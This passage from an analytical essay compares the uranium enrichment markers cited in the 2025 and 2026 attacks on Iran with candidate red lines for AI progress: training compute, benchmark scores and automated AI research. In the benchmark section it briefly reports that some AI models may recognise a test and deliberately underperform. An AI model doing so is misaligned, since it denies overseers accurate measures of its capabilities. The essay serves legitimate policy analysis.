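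Satellite pictures are a poor substitute. The agency has used commercial images to follow work at the bombed plants and saw vehicles regularly coming and going at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, but it could not tell what they were carrying.

### A marker that nobody can read

People still quote the 440.9 kg figure because it is the last one available. It supports the claim that Iran had enough material for about ten bombs in June 2025. It can't show whether Iran is closer to a bomb now, because the airstrikes may have destroyed or buried some of the uranium, and Iran may have diluted some, moved it, or enriched it further at a plant inspectors haven't found.

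This makes a threat based on the stockpile harder to use. A government that says Iran has crossed a line now has to rely on its own intelligence, which others can't check and which it may not want to publish. Such an accusation may be enough for a government that has already decided to attack, but it is much less likely to persuade allies.

Iran has also lost a way to show that it is holding back. In 2013 anyone could see in the IAEA's reports that its stock of gas enriched to 20 percent had levelled off below Netanyahu's line. Since the strikes, Iranian officials have said that the damage to their plants has stopped enrichment, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. They may be telling the truth, but they can't show it without letting inspectors in, and Iran has less reason to hold back if it gets no credit for doing so.

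Noronha suggested that expelling inspectors might be treated as a red line. An advantage is that Schelling would call this a limit of kind, since inspectors are either inside a plant or they are not. But a state can have more than one reason for refusing inspections. Iran told the agency in November 2026 that it could not discuss inspections while the American president was threatening to bomb its nuclear sites, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). Iran was also worried about leaks, as the United States was offering up to $20 million for information on the programme.

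The IAEA answers that Iran has a legal duty to accept inspections whether or not it feels threatened, which is probably right as law. But an inspector who found the missing uranium would also show an attacker where to strike, and Iran's refusal would look much the same whether it was hiding a bomb programme or protecting its last bargaining chip.

On 27 February 2026, the agency told its board that it still could not verify the uranium at the bombed sites. The United States and Israel attacked the next day, more than eight months after the last reading.

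## Citing the marker for an attack: June 2025 and February 2026

Israel could cite a two-week-old IAEA report when it attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, but Israel and the United States had no recent measurement to cite when they attacked together on 28 February 2026. Comparing what the two governments said each time gives a rough idea of how much the enrichment figures mattered to their case for attacking.

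### The case for the June 2025 attacks

In an address just after the first strikes, Netanyahu said that Iran had produced "enough highly enriched uranium for nine atom bombs" (Israel Hayom, 2025). He was right by the IAEA's accounting, which put Iran's 60 percent uranium at 9.8 significant quantities that May. Israel also gave a higher total of 15 bombs, according to Firstpost's *'Nearing the point of no return'* (2025). Iran Watch got more than two dozen from the same IAEA report by including the 5 and 20 percent uranium and assuming that each bomb needed less uranium.

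Netanyahu also said that in recent months Iran had taken steps it had never taken before to turn this uranium into a weapon. He warned that if nobody stopped it, Iran could have a bomb within a year, or within months. That is much longer than the American breakout estimate of under a week, because it includes the time to build the device. He spent much of the speech on ballistic missiles, which Iran had fired at Israel in 2024 and planned to make in the tens of thousands.

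The Israeli military claimed that Iran was approaching a "point of no return". The IDF's *Information on the Iranian Nuclear Project* (2025) listed thousands of kilograms of enriched uranium, fortified underground plants, and a secret plan to develop every component of a bomb. The military did not say what Iran would have to do to reach the point of no return, though the phrase sounds like a red line. According to the Institute for the Study of War (2025), the intelligence report behind the claim cited the IAEA's report of 31 May.

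Israel gave the public a number that could be checked, but its legal argument to the UN Security Council relied mainly on secret intelligence. In *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025*, Danon and Sa'ar (2025) called the threat "existential and imminent" and the attack the "last window of opportunity" to stop an Iranian bomb. They gave no enrichment percentage, number of bombs or breakout time. They mentioned the rapid production of highly enriched uranium, but said that a "critical development" in Iran's covert weapons programme prompted the attack.

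The letter also cited the IAEA board's 12 June finding that Iran was not complying with its safeguards obligations. Nineteen of the board's 35 members voted for the resolution, which concerned Iran's failure to explain nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites, mostly from the early 2000s or before. The board did not find that Iran was building a bomb, and enriching to 60 percent did not in itself break the safeguards agreement.

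The United States joined the attack on 22 June, bombing Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 June 2025* (2025) said the United States was defending Israel and wanted to destroy Iran's capacity to enrich uranium. It complained that Iran had refused to stop enriching "beyond the threshold needed for peaceful, civilian power generation". Most power reactors need uranium enriched to 5 percent or less, so Iran had been above that threshold since it resumed enriching to 20 percent in January 2021.

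On 19 June the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, also said that Iran could complete a weapon in a couple of weeks if its supreme leader gave the order. Her statement made the estimated time to enrich the uranium sound like the time to build the whole bomb, which American intelligence reportedly thought would take three to six months.

### What the intelligence agencies and inspectors had found

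In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, told the Senate that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. The intelligence agencies judged that Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not restarted the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. Gabbard also called Iran's uranium stockpile unprecedented for a state without nuclear weapons. In June, when reporters asked President Trump about her testimony, he said he did not care what she said, and later that she was wrong. Gabbard then said that Iran could produce a weapon within weeks to months if it decided to finish one.

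The Israeli claim was more specific. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report, June 15, 2025, Morning Edition* (2025) relays a correspondent's account of an Iranian "weapons group" that had carried out successful experiments on bomb components. According to Iran Watch, American agencies in mid-2024 dropped a longstanding assurance that Iran was not doing the key work needed for a testable device. Monash Lens' *Israel's attack on Iran* reports that the agencies also learned Iranian scientists were looking for a faster way to make a weapon.

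Both accounts could be true. Scientists can work on parts of a bomb before a leader has ordered one, and a leader may want that work done to keep the option open. Israel took the work as a sign that Iran was trying to build a bomb, while Gabbard based her testimony on whether Khamenei had given the order. Israel published too little of its evidence for outsiders to judge how far the work had gone.

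The IAEA's report of 31 May supported Israel's claims about the stockpile but not its claims about a bomb. The agency concluded that Iran had run a secret, organised nuclear programme until the early 2000s, but said it had no credible indication that such a programme was continuing. Days after the attack began, Grossi said that inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon. That lack of proof is weaker evidence against a weapons effort than it sounds, because inspectors would not normally see a small laboratory working on detonators.

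In June 2025, Iran was not known to have produced a stock of 90 percent uranium. Inspectors were well placed to find such a stock and had not found one. The Israeli and American statements did not claim that Iran had produced one.

### The case for the February 2026 attack

Before June 2025, American officials had treated 60 percent enrichment as almost equivalent to a bomb. Levite and Dalton record that Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, called a country enriching to that level "in essence a threshold nuclear weapon state". Shortly before the second war, Rubio said that Iran was "not enriching right now" but was trying to reach the point where it could.

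Two days after the attack began, the White House (2026) told Congress in a report that Iran "continues to seek the means to possess and employ nuclear weapons". It named missile sites, equipment for laying mines at sea, air defences and command centres as targets, but no nuclear sites. The attackers did hit some nuclear sites, however. Iran's Mission to the United Nations complained of two strikes on Natanz on 1 March and more on 21 March.

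In its *Letter dated 10 March 2026* (2026), the US Mission to the United Nations argued that Iran was greatly expanding missile production to overwhelm the region's air defences, which would give it a "shield" while it rebuilt its nuclear programme. On this argument, Iran would soon be too well armed for anyone to bomb it again, and the attack was a preventive one meant to keep a later preventive attack possible.

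The United States also gave other aims, including keeping ships moving through the Strait of Hormuz and protecting its forces and allies. At the Security Council on 28 February, the American representative quoted Trump's message to the Iranian people, "Your freedom is at hand", according to a UN account republished by Iran Watch. The attack killed Khamenei. Both the message and the killing could naturally have been read as signs that the United States aimed to overthrow the government, although the letter did not list that aim.

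The United States gave its fullest account on 21 April, two weeks after a ceasefire. In *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), the US State Department's legal adviser, Reed Rubinstein, listed the objectives as destroying Iran's missiles, missile production and navy, and ensuring that Iran never had nuclear weapons. The department posted the memo on its website but did not send it to journalists, according to The Algemeiner's *US Legal Adviser Says Iran War Justified by Tehran's 'Aggression' Over Decades* (2026).

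| Statement | Nuclear claim | Figure for uranium | Other grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netanyahu's address, 13 June 2025 | Iran has the material and is starting to build a weapon | Nine bombs' worth | Missiles |
| Israel's letter, 17 June 2025 | Secret weapons work has sped up | None | Missiles, attacks by allied groups |
| US letter, 27 June 2025 | Iran enriches beyond civilian needs | A civilian "threshold", with no percentage | Defence of Israel, past attacks |
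| US report to Congress, 2 March 2026 | Iran still wants nuclear weapons | None | Missiles, shipping, allies |
| US letter, 10 March 2026 | Missiles will shield a rebuilt programme | None | Shipping, US forces, allies |
| US legal memo, 21 April 2026 | Iran must never have nuclear weapons | None | Missiles, navy, a war already under way |

None of the three American documents from 2026 mentions enrichment. Officials had no current figure to cite. Trump had said that the June 2025 strikes "obliterated" Iran's nuclear sites, so it would have been awkward for him to cite the stockpile from before those strikes as evidence that Iran was weeks from a bomb.

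By November 2026, the last measured stockpile of uranium still mattered, but more in negotiations than as a reason for an attack. The United States wanted the uranium out of Iran, and that month the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council again refused to send it abroad, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*.

### From a number to a right to strike

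The UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other, with two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force, and Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments, including the US government, accept that a state may also strike first if an attack is imminent. Lawyers often cite US Secretary of State Daniel Webster, who wrote in the 1840s that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

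Normally, the evidence that an attack is imminent concerns the attack itself, such as an enemy fuelling its missiles. In June 2025 Israel did claim to be forestalling Iranian missile attacks, but its nuclear argument did not depend on any plan by Iran to use a bomb, since Iran did not have one. The argument was about the last chance to act, and it went roughly like this:

1. Iran wants to destroy Israel, and might use a nuclear weapon to do it.
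2. Once Iran has the weapon, Israel can no longer safely disarm it.
3. Iran will soon be able to build one, possibly without anybody noticing.
4. So Israel has to strike now.

Breakout time supports the third step. Once Iran could break out faster than Israel could detect it and respond, Israel would have to attack before Iran had begun. The phrase "weeks away" is therefore cited as a sign that time has run out, as a fuelled missile would be in the ordinary case. But it refers to the time left to prevent the bomb, which could run out years before any attack with it.

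Rubinstein defended this way of thinking in a footnote to his memo. He wrote that a state cannot be required to wait until a hostile country has "a nuclear warhead-tipped missile ready to launch", because the last effective chance to protect its people comes before the enemy gets the weapon. He thought judgements about imminence should also consider how destructive the weapon is, how the hostile country has behaved, and whether there will be other chances to stop it. He supported this with principles that the British lawyer Daniel Bethlehem drew up for attacks by armed groups such as terrorists, which can strike with little visible preparation.

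Rubinstein has a point that a right of self-defence means little if a state can use it only when it can no longer work. But his argument sets no clear limit on when a state may attack. American officials had put Iran's breakout time at about a week since March 2022, so by this reasoning Israel could have attacked on any day in the following three years. A short breakout time alone therefore can't show that a state has reached its last chance to act.

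A short breakout time also doesn't distinguish Iran from a country that nobody wants to bomb, such as Japan. The difference has to come from hostility, the first step in the argument, which may be why the American letters devote so much space to events like the seizure of the US embassy in 1979. Based on capability and hostility alone, Iran might also claim a right to strike Israel first, since Israel is widely believed to have nuclear weapons and had attacked Iran more than once.

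In 2026 the United States largely dropped the question of imminence. Rubinstein wrote that it "does not rely on a theory of imminence", because it was already in an armed conflict with Iran that had continued since June 2025 at the latest. He argued that if the war had never stopped, resuming attacks needed no new justification. Israel had also told the Security Council that its conflict with Iran was long-standing. This argument was useful because it required no enrichment level or breakout time, and nobody could supply either.

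### How lawyers and other governments answered

Just Security, an American law journal, published detailed replies to both the letter and the memo. In *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War*, a writer who had helped draft earlier American letters of this kind argued that Iran had made no armed attack that would justify the war and posed no imminent threat of one. The writer pointed out that in 1981, when Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor, the United States itself had held that a state may not attack another merely because the other has the military capacity to destroy it.

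Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum "Operation Epic Fury and International Law"* argued against the claim of a continuing war. The rules on when an armed conflict exists determine whether soldiers and prisoners have legal protection, and the capture of a single soldier may be enough to trigger that protection. Whether a state may attack is a separate question. For instance, Russia and Ukraine had been in an armed conflict since 2014, but that did not make Russia's 2022 invasion lawful.

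The memo also conflicts with the administration's earlier statements. Rubinstein wrote that none of the parties had declared an end to hostilities in 2025, but Trump had announced the war's "Official END" that June. In October the State Department listed it among eight wars he had ended. And if the fighting had never stopped, Trump had long since passed the 60-day limit that American law sets on hostilities without congressional approval.

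Israel had a somewhat better claim to be in a continuing conflict, because Iran fired hundreds of missiles and drones at it in April and October 2024. But each barrage followed an Israeli attack, the first on Iranian officials in Damascus and the second on Iran's allies and one of its generals. Just Security's replies show that what Israel could lawfully do in 2025 depends on who attacked whom in 2024, though they don't settle the question. Iran's uranium stockpile is not evidence of who attacked whom.

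Governments divided in familiar ways over the attacks on Iran in June 2025. The leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, affirmed Israel's right to defend itself and said Iran could never have a nuclear weapon. Russia, China and many Arab states condemned the Israeli attack. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, shared the aim of stopping an Iranian bomb but said the American strikes had no legal basis. Iran asked the UN to condemn the attacks, as the UN had condemned Israel's attack in 1981, according to The New Region's *Iran urges UN to 'condemn' Israeli, US attacks on nuclear sites* (2025). Iran's Mission to the UN wrote that Israel had "crossed every red line".

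The second war had less support among American allies. Spain and, at first, Britain limited their military cooperation with the United States to avoid taking part in what they considered an illegal war. Other European leaders turned down Trump's request for help in reopening the Strait of Hormuz. The director of the US National Counterterrorism Center resigned in March, writing that Iran had "posed no imminent threat to our nation". Iran also received little sympathy, because it had responded by firing on its neighbours. The UN Security Council addressed those attacks on 11 March in *Resolution 2817 (2026)*.

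### What part the markers played

The enrichment figures could have triggered the attacks, justified attacks that leaders wanted for other reasons, or helped persuade allies and the public to support them. There is the least evidence that the figures triggered the attacks.

Iran crossed no well-known enrichment line in June 2025. It had been enriching to 60 percent for four years and had held at least one bomb's worth of that material for three. Its stock was growing faster, but nobody had announced that a ninth or tenth bomb's worth would bring an attack, and Iran had not reached Israel's stated limit of 90 percent. But a diplomatic deadline had run out. Trump had given Iran 60 days to make a deal, and he pointed out on 13 June that it was day 61.

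The board's finding came too late to have caused the attack. Netanyahu and his defence minister approved the attack on 9 June, three days before the vote, according to a defence official quoted in the 5 Towns Jewish Times' *Iranian scientists were secretly developing nuclear weapon components*. Israel probably foresaw the vote and may have welcomed the timing.

Netanyahu said on 13 June that he had ordered the destruction of Iran's nuclear programme in November 2024, soon after Israel killed the leader of Hezbollah, and had first planned to attack at the end of April 2025. He gave that order before Iran sped up its production of 60 percent uranium in December 2024, so the later growth of the stockpile can't have been the reason for it, though it may have strengthened his resolve.

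This makes military opportunity look more important, though opportunity doesn't mean that the fear of a bomb was a pretext. In the invented example, each Iranian step did Israel 30 units of harm and a war would do it 100. If the loss of Hezbollah and of Iran's air defences reduced the harm from a war to 25, the next step would justify one, even if it was no bigger than the steps before it. By Netanyahu's account, Hezbollah's defeat also made him expect Iran to hurry towards a bomb, so the same event could make an attack both less harmful to Israel and, in his eyes, more urgent.

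Israel and the United States seem to have chosen at least the date of the 2026 attack because they had a chance to kill Khamenei, according to reports cited in Just Security's article on the letter. Trump had reportedly come close to attacking in January, after threatening to step in if Iran crushed anti-government protests, but held off because defences against Iranian retaliation were not ready. The Omani mediators said more talks were due the week after the attack. No change in Iran's uranium explains the timing, and nobody could have measured such a change.

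The markers probably had the most influence on people who had no access to secret intelligence. A parliament or a newspaper reader could not check whether Iranian scientists were testing bomb components, but they could look up the 408.6 kg figure, which came from an agency that Israel did not control. Allied support in the two wars fits this. The G7 leaders backed Israel within days in 2025, but some of the same governments were less supportive in 2026, when the Americans offered no figure that others could check.

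Two wars are too few to support a firm conclusion, and they differed in other ways. The second was longer, had wider aims and drove up the price of oil, so it would have been unpopular however much uranium inspectors had found. The closest allies also managed without a shared marker. Jewish Insider's *Trump administration memo details legal case for Iran war, cites Israeli request* (2026) reported that the United States joined the 2026 war partly at Israel's request. The two governments could compare intelligence in private. A public number matters more to governments less involved in the decision.

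### Iran threatens to go to 90

By autumn 2026, Iranians were using the enrichment scale to make threats too. On 15 November, Mohammad Javad Larijani, a former senior judiciary official and adviser to the supreme leader, rejected demands that Iran give up its uranium enriched to 60 percent. "We still need it," he said, "and for propulsion systems we may even go up to 90%." Stephen N R notes in *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* that this was not an official decision and that Larijani denied that enriching to 90 percent would necessarily mean building a bomb.

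The reference to propulsion gives Iran an excuse that is hard to dismiss. Some navies run reactors on weapons-grade uranium, and the NPT lets states without nuclear weapons use nuclear material outside the usual inspections for military purposes other than explosives. Four days earlier Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, had said that Iran needed its enriched uranium to design nuclear-powered ships and submarines, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (2026). Iran has no such vessels, and submarines would take many years to build, so they do not explain why it would need the fuel now.

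Other Iranians were more direct. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iranian Lawmaker* (2026) reported that the day before Larijani spoke, a member of parliament, Hosseinali Haji Deligani, said the people wanted Iran to build a nuclear bomb. According to Sharifi's *Influential Iranian Officials Openly Call For A Nuclear Bomb*, Khamenei had issued a religious ruling against nuclear weapons, and his death weakened the taboo on calling for them. Gulf News' *Iran's new leader Mojtaba Khamenei seen as more hawkish on nuclear arms* reported that American intelligence considers his son and successor, Mojtaba Khamenei, more willing to seek a bomb.

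Officially, Iran still regards its enrichment levels as its own concern. Press TV's *Iran mission rejects arbitrary caps on 'inalienable' right to enrichment* (2026) reports that Iran's mission in Vienna said in December that no treaty sets a ceiling of 3 percent. That is correct, and no treaty sets a limit at 90 percent either. Larijani's remark is worth making only because Iran's opponents have for years treated 90 percent as the threshold for a bomb.

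Iran risks little by threatening to enrich uranium to 90 percent. If it actually enriched to that level, it could no longer use the threat, and Israel and the United States would have their clearest public reason yet for an attack. They might not wait for proof, either. With inspectors shut out, nobody could check whether an Iranian announcement of 90 percent uranium was true or a bluff.

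## Trying the same steps on AI progress

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it, an arrangement they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A government that makes such a threat has to decide what would trigger it. Governments that threatened Iran could choose an enrichment percentage, a uranium stockpile in kilograms or a breakout time in weeks. Nobody has yet found comparably usable numbers for AI.

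### What made the nuclear markers usable

Seven features helped:

1. Enrichment is a physical quantity with agreed units. Laboratories in different countries can test the same sample and get the same percentage.
2. A known amount is enough for a known weapon. The IAEA's figure is 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.
3. Few lawful activities need uranium enriched above 20 percent, and hardly any civilian ones need 60.
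4. Analysts can convert a stockpile into a breakout time.
5. An outside body, the IAEA, took the readings, and they soon became public.
6. Iran enriched uranium at a few fixed sites, which an air force could threaten.
7. Governments expected each other to read the numbers the same way.

Iran's uranium had these features only roughly. A bomb can need less than a significant quantity, Washington and Tehran never agreed on how to calculate breakout time, and the IAEA lost its access in June 2025. But for most of two decades the numbers were good enough to use in arguments about Iran's program.

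AI has at least four candidate markers: the computing power that goes into a model, its test scores, the automation of AI research, and the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks.

| Feature | Training compute and data centres | Benchmark scores | Automated AI research | AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity in agreed units | Yes | Partly, as each test has its own scale | No | No |
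| Known amount for a known weapon | No | No | No | No |
| Few lawful uses above some level | No | No | No | No |
| Conversion into time | Yes for the computing, no for what it produces | Only by extending a trend | Only by forecast | Only by forecast |
| Outside body publishes readings | Partly, from satellite images and company data | Partly, for released models | No, companies report on themselves | No |
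| Few fixed sites | Partly, for the largest data centres | No | Partly, in the same data centres | No |
| Shared reading of the number | No | No | No | No |

Computing power does best, and it fails on the second row, which matters most.

### Sizing a data centre from above

Companies train AI models in data centres full of specialised chips. Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train a model. A data centre's capacity is how fast its chips can calculate, and analysts often express it in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, defines one H100-equivalent as the peak performance of a single Nvidia H100 chip. A data centre's capacity is like the separative work a centrifuge plant can do in a year, and training compute is like the work that has already gone into a batch of uranium.

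Outsiders can estimate this capacity without anyone's permission. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) did this for one of China's largest AI sites, a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. Because AI chips give off a lot of heat, Cottier and Bye bought satellite images, measured the cooling equipment on each building and worked out how much power the computers inside could use. One group of buildings had too little cooling to hold many AI chips. Four others had enough for 286 megawatts. Three of the four appeared to be running, based on water vapour over a cooling tower and the coloured smears that turning fans produce in the images. Cottier and Bye then used Huawei's chip sales to infer roughly what was in the racks.

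They estimated that Horinger had 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They were 90 percent confident that the true figure was between 36,000 and 141,000. Even the top of that range is only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity.

Construction is visible too. According to the timeline in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, land clearing began in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025, the second by May 2026 and the third by August. A foreign government would have had more than a year and a half to notice the site before it did any computing. Iran built Fordow under a mountain, but Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that the data centres for leading AI models are too large and give off too much heat to put underground easily.

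AI computing capacity can be measured, so a government could state a limit in H100-equivalents that a rival would understand, but it would have trouble choosing one that lasted. Epoch AI found that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Horinger's 81,000 H100-equivalents would have matched the world record that month. Two years later, that capacity made it a large site but left it far behind the leader.

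A whole country is harder to measure than a single campus. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, write that published estimates of China's total data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. Iran had four declared enrichment plants, while their own count for China covers more than 1,000 facilities and over 60 companies, although many of these have little to do with AI.

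### What the chips are doing

A satellite can show that a data centre is running but not what its chips are computing. The same chips can train a new model, answer customers' questions or recommend videos. Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI computing power probably does not go to the most advanced AI. AI therefore has no equivalent of 60 percent enrichment, above which an innocent explanation is hard to find. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold imagines American officials who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud computing service.

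Inspectors inside the building could in principle find out. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from the research organisation RAND, discusses why states would be reluctant to let them in. In one essay, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that an "IAEA for AI" would not work because AI, unlike the nuclear industry, is not a narrow niche. An inspector at a nuclear power plant learns little about the country's conventional forces, but one trying to find out what an AI model was for might have to see its algorithms, its training data and how the state planned to use it, which could expose military and commercial secrets.

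This seems right for the models themselves, but less so for the hardware. An inspector could count chips, and perhaps tell whether they were training a model or running a finished one, without learning everything about the model. But methods for doing that are still immature, and a chip count would not show what the model could do.

### Compute thresholds in law and in a draft treaty

Lawmakers have already drawn lines on training compute. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model and reduce its risks. California's law on frontier AI, signed in September 2025, set its threshold at 10²⁶. President Biden had used the same number in a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked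 in January 2025.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, contains a draft treaty with much lower thresholds. The treaty would ban new training above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring above 10²². Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored site; a cluster of that size cost about $500,000 in 2025. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that wants to halt frontier AI development because it expects superhuman AI to cause human extinction. They accept that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty.

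The laws attach legal duties to their thresholds and do not threaten force. But the 20 percent limit on uranium also began as an administrative compromise and became a matter of war and peace only much later. Powers of ten are round numbers, and each law that uses one adds a precedent for the next. By Schelling's reasoning, 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ could become a focal point even if nothing special happens at that number.

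Such a line would also convert into time. Horinger's chips can do about 1.6 × 10²⁰ simple (8-bit) operations a second at their peak, according to Epoch AI. If a site runs at half its peak speed and puts every chip to work on the same model, the time is

time = operations ÷ (peak speed × 0.5)

| Training compute | Where the number appears | 16 H100s | Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Draft treaty, monitoring starts | 7 days | 2 minutes | 9 seconds |
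| 10²⁴ | Draft treaty, ban starts | 2 years | 3.5 hours | 15 minutes |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | 20 years | 35 hours | 2.5 hours |
| 10²⁶ | California's law | 200 years | 14 days | 1 day |

Real training runs are slower, since few use a whole campus and many need more precise arithmetic. Still, the first column shows that the treaty's limits fit together as the caps in the 2015 nuclear deal did. Someone who trained a model in secret on the largest unmonitored cluster would need two years to reach the banned level, which leaves time to catch them. By the same calculation, an owner of a large data centre who broke the treaty openly would need hours. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this worry and write that a state might need a decade or more to rebuild if countries dismantled their chips and the factories that make them, but they chose to keep existing chips running so that people could go on using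 today's AI.

The calculation resembles the one for breakout time. Iran's centrifuges would have produced enough material for a bomb after 5,200 SWU of work on natural uranium, whereas 10²⁶ operations on Horinger's chips produce a model, and nobody knows in advance how dangerous it will be. Scher and colleagues set their thresholds low because, they say, nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous abilities.

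### The amount keeps shrinking

Even if someone found the dangerous amount of computing, it would not stay the same, because researchers need less computing to reach a given level of ability as their algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the requirement falls to a third of its previous level each year. At that rate, a model that took 10²⁵ operations to train would take about 3.3 × 10²⁴ a year later, 1.1 × 10²⁴ after two years and 3.7 × 10²³ after three. By then, its developer could train an equally capable model well below the draft treaty's ban.

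By contrast, producing a kilogram of weapons-grade uranium takes the same amount of separative work as it did in 1954, though better centrifuges do it faster. If that amount fell as fast as the requirement for AI, the 5,200 SWU for one bomb would drop to about 1,700 in a year and 21 in five years. Twenty-seven of Iran's oldest centrifuges could do that much work in a year. Even the dispute over the IAEA's figure for plutonium concerns only a factor of two.

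The treaty's two-year margin would shrink in the same way. After one year of average progress, the cluster of 16 chips could match the original 10²⁴-operation model in eight months, and after two years, in about twelve weeks. This is why the draft also bans some research into better algorithms. Checking compliance with that ban would be much harder than counting chips. The draft relies on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work to watch the researchers, who probably number in the thousands or tens of thousands.

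Average rates of progress also hide jumps. The transformer architecture, which most modern language models use, cut the necessary computing by a factor of about seven, or roughly two years' progress at once. If a company finds another improvement of that size and keeps it secret, a fixed threshold can suddenly lose much of its meaning.

### DeepSeek's R1

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that competed with leading American ones but cost considerably less to develop and needed much less infrastructure. DeepSeek attributed this partly to better algorithms. Stock markets fell. According to a report that AI Frontiers quotes, senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, as were many American developers.

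A ranking of Chinese companies by their chips and data centres would have placed DeepSeek too low. Arnold's essay recommends also watching algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from less data. That is sensible, but satellites cannot see these things, since a new algorithm may be a few pages of text on a company's private network.

R1 does not show that size is irrelevant. Scher and colleagues put its training at around 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the level they would ban, and DeepSeek needed thousands of chips. A rule requiring every large cluster to be monitored would have covered it. But on the simple assumptions above, Horinger could repeat that computation in about 14 hours, and no government treats Horinger as 14 hours away from a weapon. An analyst could have inferred from R1's training compute that DeepSeek was a serious developer, but not that it had nearly caught up.

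### Benchmark scores

Benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do, come closer to measuring what governments fear. A limit on a model's score in designing pathogens or breaking into computers would apply directly to a dangerous ability.

Most tests have a top score, however, and models soon approach it. Like a breakout time near zero, a test that every new model passes no longer shows how fast anything is changing. One remedy is to combine many tests into one scale, as Epoch AI (2025) does with its Capabilities Index. The index can compare today's leading models with others that used 100,000 times less training compute. But an index number has no natural meaning, so someone would have to explain to a president why 160 was tolerable and 170 was a reason to attack.

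METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a scale with no upper limit. It measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and finds the longest ones a model can complete about half the time. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) includes an estimate based on this measure from a researcher at a leading AI company. The researcher thought the length was doubling about every four months and that models needed perhaps five more doublings to reach 40 hours, which would take 20 months, until the spring of 2027. Forty hours is a good candidate for a focal point, since it is a normal working week in many countries. But the 20 months comes from extrapolating a trend, while a breakout estimate starts from the amount of work left to do, which nobody knows in this case.

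A score is also less informative about a model than an enrichment level is about uranium. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis notes that developers cannot predict how good their next model will be at a skill such as finding flaws in software. After training, they can make it considerably more capable with further tuning and extra tools, so a score reflects only what testers have got out of it so far. Unlike uranium, some models may also recognise a test and deliberately underperform. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on this behaviour.

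Foreign governments may never see the most important scores. Field and colleagues asked whether companies would release models that could do AI research. Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep such models for their own use and a fifth expected a public release. Companies want to stay ahead of competitors, and chips that serve customers can't be used for research at the same time. But companies also need revenue, and some researchers thought this would force them to sell the models.

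### Automated AI research as a red line

Hendrycks and Khoja, who defend the MAIM proposal, would draw a more specific line at "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors with no human direction. They distinguish this from the present, when AI helps human researchers. Hendrycks gives the example of thousands of AIs doing fully automated research. The fear is that each generation of AI would build a better one faster, until one country had an overwhelming lead or lost control of its AI.

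The point where people stop directing the research is an attractive place for a line because it looks like one of Schelling's limits of kind, since people either direct the research or they do not. An international group of scientists meeting in Beijing proposed a similar line, that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance.

Companies are gradually automating their research, and even they seem unsure how far they have got. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress. AI was writing most of its production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Its new model, Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment, according to the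 news site Decrypt's account of the report.

The next month Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of the same laboratory, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Google had released four Gemini 4 models in just over five weeks. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) adds that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process ran on its own, and that he stressed humans would keep overseeing it.

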